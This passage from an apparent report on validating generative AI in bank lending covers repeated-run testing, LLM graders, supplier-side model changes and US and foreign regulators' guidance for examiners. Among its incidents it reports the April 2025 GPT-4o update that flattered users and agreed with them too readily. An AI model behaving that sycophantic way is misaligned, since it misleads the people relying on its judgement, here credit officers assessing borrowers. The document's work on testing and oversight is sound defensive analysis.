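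More time can improve the result when a model gets feedback on its work. For *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed laboratory gave models 134 tasks with feedback from the environment and let them work for 12 hours. On the fitted curve, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from about 30 points after one hour to about 51 after 12. Scores in DELEGATE-52 fell over time, and the difference in feedback is the most likely explanation. An agent that runs a program gets an error signal when the program crashes, but a model that misfiles an expense gets no such signal.

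Agents generally get less feedback when working on documents than on code. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of 210 document tasks, found that agents did substantially worse when a task required them to keep track of changes across many steps. Some steps in a loan file allow an immediate check, but the check can miss an omission. For example, an agent can add up the listed monthly repayments and compare the sum with the stated total, but the two can match even if the list leaves out a second mortgage.

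Automatic checks on edits could prevent some of the damage. *RevGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks whether an AI edit is authorised for the current version of a document before saving it. This could stop an agent from changing a figure without authorisation, but it can't establish that an authorised change is correct.

Correcting an error in one place may not be enough. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether language models that changed one fact in a scientific manuscript also revised the statements that depended on it. The best system missed about 30% of the dependent statements that did not repeat the fact directly. Suppose a credit officer notices the missing mortgage and tells the model to correct the applicant's total debt from $12,000 to $212,000. The model might change the figure but leave a sentence on the next page that describes the applicant's borrowing as modest.

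## Which validation methods work for generative AI?

Banks disagree about whether to validate generative AI at all. Risk.net surveyed 13 banks for *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026), published a few days before the new US guidance. Only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default, according to the summary in Risk.net's *Risk Management* section. The others, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided according to the level of risk. Risk.net noted in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* that most banks had classified Microsoft Copilot and other generative AI applications as productivity tools rather than models, which let them skip validation and give the tools to staff quickly.

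Model risk management has long assumed that the same inputs produce the same output, as *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance* points out. A model that estimates default risk fits this assumption. If it returns 2% for a given income and set of debts, it will return 2% again for the same figures. But a language model that receives the same loan file twice may write two different summaries, and both may be acceptable.

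*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by seven Wells Fargo employees in a personal capacity, is a detailed attempt to adapt the 2011 system. It keeps the system's three parts of validation and adds new tests to each. The paper reports no results from using the tests, so the scheme is a sensible checklist but not evidence that the tests catch errors. The table shows roughly how much of each part still applies.

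| Part of validation | What carries over | What has to change | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Stating the purpose, documenting choices, comparing the model with a simpler method | Reviewers examine the whole application, including its prompts and settings | Inspecting the training data; explaining the model's behaviour in general |
| Outcomes analysis | Comparing outputs with evidence, testing unusual inputs | Several measures of quality, many runs of each task, automatic graders that need validation too | Back-testing free text against one right answer |
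| Ongoing monitoring | Baselines, thresholds and a plan for bad results | Regular tests for changes the supplier has made | Relying on the supplier's version name or announcements |

### Conceptual soundness without the training data

Reviewers can usually read the code and check the data behind a bank's own credit default model, but they usually can't do either for a language model from an outside supplier. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it virtually impossible to test the integrity of the data behind such models, and ask reviewers to study the published research on the model's weaknesses instead. This is a poor substitute, because the research may concern an earlier version of the model and little of it uses anything like a bank's loan files.

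Reviewers can learn more from the parts the bank controls. The bank writes the prompt, chooses which documents the model receives and sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. In the Wells Fargo scheme, developers have to justify each of these choices and consider how much text the model can take in at once. If the bank's longest loan files exceed that limit, the application may drop the last few pages and miss a second mortgage listed there. A reviewer can find this problem before launch by measuring the files.

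Explaining the output is much harder. Some established methods estimate how much each input contributed to a result, but with text they are slow and often work only on single words. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest linking every fact in a summary to the passage it came from. A credit officer can then check each fact against its source, but the links explain only one summary at a time and don't show what the summary left out. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to explain how a generative model behaves across all its inputs.

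Comparison with a simpler method also works well for generative AI. The simpler method could be a program that copies the most important sentences from a document instead of writing new ones. Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani (2025), in *Responsible Innovation*, ask banks to consider first whether they need a language model at all, since fixed rules can handle many routine tasks and are easier to audit. They also suggest combining the two. For example, a language model could extract the monthly repayments from an applicant's letters, and an ordinary program could add them up and apply the bank's lending rules. Reviewers could then validate the program with the old methods and would need the new ones only for the language model.

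### Checking text against its source

A reviewer can check free text sooner than a default forecast, although deciding what to measure is difficult. The reviewer can compare a summary with the bank statements the same afternoon, but has to wait a year to find out whether a 2% default forecast was right.

For summaries, Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose three measures: whether the text covers all the key points, whether it misstates any facts, and whether it is coherent and grammatical. A summary can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a loan file contains 20 key facts, and the summary states 18 of them correctly and adds nothing false. A check for false statements would give it full marks. A check for completeness would give it 90%, a high score even if one of the two missing facts is the borrower's second mortgage. A bank therefore needs a short list of facts that a summary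 must never omit, and should count omissions from that list separately.

For some tasks, the file contains no right answer to check the model against. Two experienced officers may read the same documents and disagree about whether a borrower is a moderate or a high risk. If they agree on only 85% of files, it makes little sense to require a model to agree with one of them on 95%. The bank can ask several officers to rate each test file, and look for model answers that none of them would defend. It can also back-test the final lending decisions in the usual way, but that takes a year or more and doesn't show which step caused a bad loan.

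An average can hide a group of files on which the model does badly. If a model is right on 98% of 900 ordinary files and on 70% of 100 files from self-employed applicants, it is right on 95% overall. In the Wells Fargo scheme, reviewers use a computer to group similar texts, then measure performance in each group. They also alter the inputs slightly, by adding misspellings, swapping in synonyms or reordering the documents, and check whether the output keeps its meaning. This resembles the old test of raising an applicant's income by 1%.

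### Repeating the same task

One good answer doesn't show how often a model answers well. Validation should therefore look at the spread of answers over many runs, as the conference organiser Informa Connect advises. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) describes a way to do this without access to the model's workings.

The tester fixes the prompt and settings and runs the task many times, each time in a new session with no memory of the others. The tester then sorts the answers into categories, so that "approve" and "I would approve this loan" count as the same answer. The share of answers in each category estimates how likely the model is to give that answer. The tester then repeats the process with a changed prompt. The change might be a slight rewording, a remark a user could plausibly add, a fact about the applicant's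 background or an extreme scenario.

One measure of the shift is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes:

distance = ½ × Σ |new share − old share|

Suppose a bank repeatedly asks a model what to do with one application. With the original prompt, 90% of the answers are to approve it, 8% to refer it to a specialist and 2% to decline it. After a small change in wording, the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%.

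| Answer | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Refer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Decline | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The formula halves the sum of 0.20 to give a distance of 0.10, because an answer that moves from one category to another changes both shares. A distance of 0.10 means that ten answers in every hundred have moved, and a distance of 1 would mean that the two prompts had no answers in common.

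The distance doesn't measure the harm a shift does. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also give each answer a cost and calculate the average. Suppose the applicant deserves approval, a referral costs $50 in staff time, and a wrongful refusal costs $1,000 in lost profit. The average cost per answer rises from $24 to $57.50. If all ten answers had moved from "approve" to "refer" instead, the distance would still be 0.10, but the average cost would have risen only to $29.

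Chance also produces some distance between samples. Even if the rewording had no effect, two samples of 50 runs would be at least 0.10 apart about one time in six. With 100 runs in each sample, that would happen about 3% of the time.

### One borrower, five prompts

Garcia-Lorite and Merino tried the method on a made-up borrower who earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 a year towards debts and had missed no payments. Their prompt defined low risk as debt payments below 30% of income and no missed payments, medium risk as debt payments of 30% to 50% of income or one missed payment, and high risk as debt payments above 50% of income or at least two missed payments. This borrower's debt payments took 40% of income, so the right answer was medium risk.

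Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, was asked the same question in five wordings, with 100 runs and temperatures of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.0. The share of right answers depended strongly on the wording, although the facts and rules stayed the same. The wrong answer observed was "high". Telling the model to review the ratio or calculate it first was not enough to fix the problem, and sometimes made the answers worse.

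In one wording of the prompt, the model had to give the classification first and an explanation on the next line. It sometimes answered "high risk", worked out the 40%, and then corrected its answer to "medium risk". This wording was right every time if testers counted the whole answer, but not if they counted only the first classification. In a decision chain, a program that read just the first line would pass "high risk" to the next step, and the borrower might be refused or pay more. Garcia-Lorite and Merino sorted the answers by hand, but a bank with thousands of answers would need a program to sort them, and would have to validate that program too.

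The test covered only one borrower and one small model, so it doesn't show how often language models misclassify borrowers. An ordinary program could divide 24,000 by 60,000 and apply the rules correctly every time, which is a reason to try a simpler method first.

Their second experiment shows how the method could detect unwanted influences. It asked the same model to name the best music album ever, a question with no right answer. At the lowest temperature, the user's remark "I am Spanish" moved the answers by a distance of 0.10, while "I am American" moved them by 0.54 and changed the most common choice from *The Dark Side of the Moon* to *Abbey Road*. Musical taste may reasonably vary with nationality, but if the same remark changed a credit decision, the bank would have to investigate at once.

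The method can also test a safeguard. At the highest temperature, the model chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% of runs, but in only 4% when the user had said in an earlier message that they disliked it. When the researchers put that remark in the same message as the question, the album did not appear in any of 300 runs. A bank therefore needs to test an instruction in the same place where its application will put it.

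### How many trials are enough?

No failures in 300 runs is good evidence, but it does not mean that failures never happen. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The rule of thumb for redoing finished files therefore applies here too. If 300 trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

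| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a month at that rate, in 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If a developer changes the prompt after each failure and stops at the first set of 300 trials without a failure, the evidence is weaker than the table indicates, because some sets will have no failures by chance.

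Detecting rare answers also takes large samples. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino increased one album test from 50 runs to 300, the number of different albums in the answers rose from seven to 11. The extra albums had little effect on the overall distribution. In lending, though, an answer that appears once in 200 runs might be to approve a borrower with no income.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Running one loan file 300 times shows how the model handles that file, but says little about the next applicant. Suppose a bank runs 30 files ten times each. If failures on the same file have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth only about 55 independent ones:

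300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

The limit then rises from 1% to more than 5%. A bank with a fixed budget should generally test more files, and repeat only enough of them to see how much the answers vary. But Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that a customer who uses a closed model through its supplier's interface can't verify that separate runs are independent.

### Language models as graders

Most banks don't have enough staff time to read thousands of summaries, so developers often have a language model grade them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe three ways to look for false statements, each with a limitation that matters for loan files.

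A grader can compare each part of the summary with the source and flag contradictions. This will catch a wrong income but not the missing mortgage, because the summary has no sentence about the mortgage to check. Another method generates the summary several times and treats disagreement between the versions as a sign that the model made something up. It will miss any mistake that the model makes every time. The last method has a model turn the summary's main facts into questions, answer them independently and compare the answers. Because the questions come from the summary, none of them will cover a debt it left out. To find omissions, the grader has to start from the bank statements and check whether each important fact is in the summary.

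A grader is effectively another model, so the bank needs to validate it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say banks should always have people assess a sample of the same outputs to find out how wrong the grader may be. Suppose people and a grader both assess 1,000 summaries, of which 50 are bad.

| | Bad summaries | Good summaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader fails | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Grader passes | 10 | 912 | 922 |
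| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The grader agrees with the people on 95.2% of the summaries. That sounds impressive, but a grader that passed everything would agree on 95%. The more useful figures are the share of bad summaries it catches (80%) and the share of good ones it wrongly fails (4%). With these, the bank can correct the grader's results on later summaries:

true share of bad summaries = (share failed − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

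Here that is (7.8% − 4%) ÷ (80% − 4%), or 5%.

The correction works only while the grader stays the same. Suppose its supplier changes it and it now catches 50% of bad summaries instead of 80%. It will fail 63 of the next thousand summaries. Using the old catch rate, the bank will calculate that about 3% are bad and conclude that its summaries have improved, although 5% are still bad. The bank should therefore use the grader to regrade a fixed set of human-assessed summaries whenever the grader or the model that writes the summaries may have changed.

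The catch rate can take a lot of work to measure, because a random sample of 200 summaries would include only about ten bad ones. If the grader caught eight of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Planting errors, as in the tests of human reviewers, gives the bank more bad examples for the same effort.

Graders also make some of the same mistakes as the models they grade. In Kohli's study, nine models did a task close to checking a summary against its source, and they tended to be wrong on the same cases, so adding more graders helps little. If the output has a fixed structure, such as a table of debts, an ordinary program can compare it with the source more reliably, as the programs that scored DELEGATE-52 did.

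Human assessments can also be unreliable, especially if reviewers only say whether they like the output. A credit officer with a sales target may give a thumbs-up to the summary that makes a loan easiest to approve.

### When the supplier changes the model

A bank's own loan-default model stays the same until somebody at the bank changes it, but the supplier of a language model can change it overnight, deliberately or by mistake. Customers have often noticed problems before the supplier understood what was wrong.

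In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed its tests. Automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for excessive agreement.

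The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI said can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A credit officer who asked the new version whether a borrower looked sound might have been more likely to hear yes, particularly if the question hinted at the answer. Neutral test questions could easily have missed that, so a bank should also include some leading ones.

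In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problems to faults in its infrastructure and states that the company never lowers quality because of demand. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025). It affected only a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another fault corrupted some of the output. The third, in software that prepares the model to run on certain chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

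Anthropic found the causes of a drop in Claude's quality only after many users had complained, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different machines, which made the complaints hard to interpret. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read.

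Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products. This time the faults were in the products built around the models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. On 26 March it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with it, but wider tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

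The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing it, partly because of an unrelated experiment running only inside the company. The company later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Customers had complained publicly for weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported a week before the company's explanation. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analysed logs of 6,852 of her Claude Code sessions and found that performance had fallen against her own baseline, according to the blog cozypet. Her tasks may also have changed, so this wasn't a controlled test. But she needed only logs of ordinary work, not access to the model, and a bank could keep similar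 logs.

| Change | How long it lasted | Would fixing the model version have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 5 days | Yes, for customers able to stay on the old version |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers, 2025 | 30 days | No |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code, 2026 | 34 days | No, but users could change the setting |
| Claude Code bug that cleared earlier reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | No |
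| Instruction to keep answers short, 2026 | 4 days | No |

### Version pinning

Many suppliers let customers choose a dated version of a model instead of always receiving the latest one. This practice, called version pinning, protects a bank against deliberate retraining like the GPT-4o update and gives it time to test a new version before switching. If a bank allows automatic updates, the model it uses may no longer be the one it validated.

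As the table shows, pinning does less against the other kinds of change. In 2025 a customer could have requested the same version of Claude Sonnet 4 every day and still received worse answers, because the faults were in the machines and software that ran it. Anthropic's incident record lists its direct interface for developers among the affected services. The three problems in 2026 affected the finished product but not that interface, so a bank that had built its own application on the interface would have avoided them.

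A bank should therefore pin everything it can, including the application, the prompts and the settings, and record what it can't. It also needs a plan to validate a replacement by the time the supplier retires the pinned version. Running a downloadable model on its own servers would give the bank more control, but its engineers could then make the same kinds of mistake, probably with far fewer users to notice them.

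### Fixed test sets

A bank can detect changes that pinning can't prevent by running the same test files at regular intervals and comparing the results with the original baseline. This check would probably have exposed Equifax's scoring error. The distributional method suits this check because the bank can measure how far the answers to each prompt have moved even if nobody knows which answer is best. If the bank compared the answers only with last week's, it would miss a slow change, as happens with drift among applicants.

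A test needs enough files to detect a small drop in accuracy. Suppose a model normally handles 95% of test files correctly and falls to 92%, a drop of about the size Anthropic found in 2026. With 200 independent files and a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the bank would detect the drop in fewer than half of its tests. With 1,000 files, it would detect the drop about 97% of the time.

Intermittent faults are harder to catch. If a fault affects 1% of requests, a test with 100 requests has a 37% chance of missing it. Even if one request is affected, a single odd answer is easy to dismiss. Spreading the tests across the day would help, since a fault may be much worse at some hours than at others.

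A test set also has to resemble real use. A set of single questions could not have triggered the Claude Code bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic has said that more of its staff will now use the exact public version. Similarly, the Wells Fargo scheme has validators compare the outputs of the development and live systems, which may differ even with the same prompt and settings.

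Over time the test files will become less like the bank's current applications, so staff need to add new ones. They should keep some of the old files, or they won't be able to tell a change in the model from a change in the test. They should also keep the set private, because if the supplier trains a later model on the files, that model could score better on the test without doing any better on new applicants.

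### Contract terms

A contract can cover some of what testing misses. Tavasoli and colleagues want contracts for cloud services to address security, data location and continuity of service. For a language model, a bank should also ask for notice of changes, a minimum period in which it can keep using an old version, and quick reports of faults. The contract's definition of a change should include changes to default settings and hidden instructions, because two of the three problems with Claude Code in 2026 came from deliberate changes of that kind.

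A supplier can't notify customers of a fault it hasn't found. In the 2025 case, a contract requiring immediate disclosure would not have helped for most of August. Suppliers may also disagree with customers about what is worth reporting. OpenAI thought its GPT-4o update was too subtle to announce, but later concluded that there was no such thing as a small launch. A large bank may be able to negotiate stricter terms, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard contract.

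Contract terms on reporting faults are still worth having because they can limit the harm afterwards. If a supplier discloses that a model was faulty from 5 August to 4 September, the bank could recheck the loan files the model handled in that period, starting with loans it has approved but not yet paid out. It can identify those files only if it has recorded the date, model version, prompt and settings for each output.

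## How are regulators treating generative AI in banks?

US regulators left generative AI out of their model risk guidance in April 2026 but kept asking banks about it. By November, state supervisors and the OCC had each published a guide to help examiners assess it. Other countries have mostly chosen to cover it with general rules on models or on AI.

### What the exclusion leaves out

A footnote to the guidance's definition of a model excludes generative AI and AI agents. The only reasons the Federal Reserve and the other agencies gave were that these technologies are new and changing rapidly. They said a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so a machine-learning model that estimates default risk gets the same treatment as an older statistical one.

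A single lending process can include both kinds of tool. For example, an LLM might extract an applicant's income from bank statements, and a statistical model might use that figure to estimate the chance of default. The guidance covers the statistical model but not the LLM. However, the agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its inherent risk, so the default model's validators have good reason to test the extraction too. If the LLM instead writes a risk note that goes straight to a credit officer, no covered model uses the note, and a validator following the guidance might never check it.

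The agencies acknowledged that vendors of ordinary models may withhold their code, data and methods, and said the principles apply anyway. Suppliers of language models usually withhold the same things, so secrecy doesn't explain why language models are excluded.

The agencies also planned a request for information, a list of questions to the public that often comes before new guidance. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms on technology, warned that until they did, examiners would rely on their own judgement.

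By the summer of 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, according to Tolomia (2026), who cited Reuters. Examiners asked about higher-risk uses such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and about human review and emergency shutdown. They were mainly gathering facts and did not require particular practices. Anand and colleagues reported that by October US regulators also wanted to know whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

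### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC published its framework on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI), from an executive order issued that autumn. The term covers everything US law had called AI, as well as the technology's promise and growing capabilities, so an ordinary fraud-detection model counts as SI. But the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative AI and agents, because the April guidance already covers the rest. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, then had a person review, edit and approve it. It plans to update the framework regularly.

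The framework groups sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and vendor risk, into six pillars. The examples in this table apply each pillar to a bank that uses AI to summarise loan files.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may summarise uploaded documents but not contact the applicant |
| Risk | What happens if its output is unfit for use | The bank lends to someone who can't repay |
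| Control | How the bank prevents wrong or unsafe actions | An officer approves each summary before anyone uses it |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager receives the error rates |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from a failure | Staff can go back to reading the files themselves |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testers rerun a fixed set of loan files |

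Examiners are not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a faulty AI summary leads to a bad loan, the loss is a credit loss, and the bank should manage AI's contribution to it along with its other credit risks. The bank also does not have to set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk its board is willing to accept) for AI.

### Risk by consequence

A bank may rate each use of AI by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", or how far the system acts in place of a person. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

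Such an agent would normally fall outside the April definition of a model, so a bank that relied on its model inventory to find risky AI could miss it.

The idea of tracking how much agency a system has is older than the framework. In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, compared AI in banking with electronic trading, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). Traders used the technology first to inform their decisions, then as a co-pilot, and finally as an agent that traded for them. Hsu urged banks to put controls between these phases.

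*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors, including whether a decision is reversible and which other systems depend on it. The criteria might give these ratings for four imagined uses, which are illustrative and not the OCC's.

| Use | Sophistication | Likely harm from an error | Who acts | Plausible rating |
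|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading LLM drafts notes of internal meetings | High | Staff correct the notes | A person | Low |
| A statistical model flags card payments for review | Medium | A genuine payment is delayed | A person | Medium |
| An LLM summarises loan files | High | The bank makes a loan it can't undo | A person who relies on the summary | High |
| A fixed-rule agent sends refunds | Low | Money leaves the bank | The agent | High |

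### Two forms of human oversight

The OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system while it works and can intervene. Morrison Foerster notes that the monitor needs "authority and practical ability" to intervene. If an agent sends ten payments a minute and a monitor takes 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, 150 payments will have gone out. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on whether the bank can get the money back.

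Volume also affects human reviewers, and it is one factor a bank may consider when deciding how much human involvement a use needs. An officer who reviews 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. In Lijo's example, where 10% of drafts contain errors, 12 minutes of checking would leave errors in about 0.9% of files. If the bank doubled the load to 80 files, the officer would have six minutes for each, and errors would remain in about 3%, even though a person would still approve every file.

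### Model risk management by another route

The OCC loosely brings some of the excluded systems back under model risk management. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, certain principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring AI. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to a system's consequences and how quickly it changes. The bank may also allow for output that varies between runs and models that a supplier updates continuously.

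These are the right things to adapt to, but the wording allows a bank to test less as well as more. One bank could read it as a reason to retest a language model every week, while another could decide that full validation isn't worthwhile because its supplier changes the model too often.

The OCC is more specific about monitoring, which it says may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Suppose a bank's AI handles 12,000 loan files a year and makes a $50 error on 2% of them and a $500,000 error on one in 10,000. On average, the small errors would cost about $12,000 a year and the large ones about $600,000. But a report on average accuracy would reflect almost only the small errors, because they are 200 times as common.

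Rare errors are also easy to miss. In this example, the bank has a 30% chance of going a whole year without a large error, which might convince its managers that none can happen. If staff checked a random 5% of files, they would have only about a 6% chance of including a large error in a year's sample. To find such errors, a bank needs to check every file automatically for the most expensive mistakes, or test how the system handles unusual cases.

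### A guide without expectations

The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no expectations for banks. The OCC says the framework creates no enforceable standard, and it doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may use the framework at community banks but should adjust their work to the bank's size and to what its AI does.

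Large banks will probably study the guidance closely so they can answer questions an examiner may ask, such as who can stop an AI agent. Schroeder (2026) noted in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even when it isn't binding.

### Slow decline and too much trust

The framework's monitoring component is the most useful against slow deterioration. Banks can set thresholds according to how fast a system changes, which suits a language model whose supplier may alter it without notice. The components on purpose and risk help less because they suggest a fresh assessment before deployment and after a material change. A slow decline might never include an obvious material change, so the bank would still need to compare results with a fixed baseline.

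The framework could also make over-reliance worse if banks apply it carelessly. Because human oversight can lower a system's risk rating, a bank may be tempted to add a reviewer and treat the system as safer. A bank that only counted reviewers would give the same rating to the careless team described earlier, which caught 10% of errors, and the careful team, which caught 80%. Examiners could use the framework's components on testing and independent challenge to ask for evidence of what reviewers catch, such as results from planted errors, before accepting the lower rating.

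An examiner who finds a problem may still have trouble getting the bank to fix it. US agencies have restricted their use of "matters requiring attention", confidential orders to fix a problem or face possible enforcement, according to the Miami Herald. The agencies want examiners to focus on material financial risks. Critics object that this weakens examiners' power over lapses in controls or governance, which may cause losses only later. A summariser that gets slightly worse each month illustrates their concern, since the bank may have no material loss until the loans default.

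The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap these limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her party was mainly concerned about cybersecurity, but the limits would also apply to an examiner worried about loan files.

### State supervisors

State supervisors published a guide to examining banks' use of AI seven weeks before the OCC released its framework, which the OCC described as the first guidance on how examiners should question banks about AI. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released the guide on 16 September 2026 for use at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial firms, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that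 it contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Like the OCC's framework, the guide covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

States supervise about 79% of US banks, so the guide could reach far more banks than the OCC's, though many of the largest have national charters. State-chartered banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, so the same bank could have a state examiner with a written list of questions about its LLM and a federal examiner who relies largely on judgement.

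The US Treasury has published a lexicon of AI terms and a risk management framework for financial firms. Krieg DeVault's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions* describes them as the first parts of a six-part initiative, developed with industry to help firms adopt AI more securely and consistently.

### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the EU

No major foreign regulator discussed here has copied the American exclusion. The table gives the position in December 2026.

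| Jurisdiction | Main text | Does it cover generative AI? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Model risk guidance of April 2026 | No | In effect, but not binding |
| US, national banks | OCC framework | Yes | Examiners may use it |
| US, states | State supervisors' guide | Yes | Examiners may use it |
| Britain | SS1/23 | It can, because a model's output may be qualitative | In effect since May 2024 for banks with approved capital models |
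| Canada | Guideline E-23 | Yes, through a definition that includes AI methods | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk, proposed in November 2025 | Yes, including agents | Proposal allowed a 12-month transition |
| EU | AI Act | Yes, with stricter duties for some uses | Applies in stages |

In Britain and Canada, a bank can start from the model risk rules and decide how strictly to apply them to a language model, while an American bank has to build its own approach from several sources. Starting from the existing rules is simpler, but it doesn't solve the technical problem of validating free text.

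Singapore's financial regulator proposed separate guidelines for AI rather than extending rules on models. Its consultation ran until the end of January 2026, so a bank using the full transition period would not have to comply until 2027 at the earliest.

EU law depends more on what a system does. The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Suppliers must enable the people overseeing any high-risk system to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

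The Act also exempts systems that only prepare for a high-risk assessment, provided they do not profile people. A bank might argue that summarising an applicant's documents qualifies, but a summary of someone's finances could well count as profiling. If the exemption did apply, the Act's strictest duties would not cover an early step in the lending process where information can be permanently lost.

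Foreign supervisors are also concerned about sudden failures. Anand and colleagues reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, for fear that advances in AI could disrupt markets sooner than expected. Better plans would help after a cyberattack but would do little about a model whose accuracy declined unnoticed.

### Wait for the technology to settle

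*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) explains the position American agencies took in April, that generative AI changes too quickly for definitive formal guidance to be practical. This view has some merit, because detailed rules written for chatbots in 2023 would be of little use to a bank whose AI agents now send payments.

*Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI. This position is compatible with strict treatment of lending, so it doesn't justify waiting in every case.

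Waiting is a problem because banks are already using the technology. If a bank began summarising 1,000 loan files a month with an LLM at the start of May, it would have processed 7,000 by the end of November, and many of the resulting loans would run for years. AI also may not stabilise soon. Stanley concluded that banks still have to deal with the risks without definitive guidance.

In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system, and they want lawmakers to take the opposite approach from the agencies that left AI agents out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

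### Treat it as an ordinary operational and supplier risk

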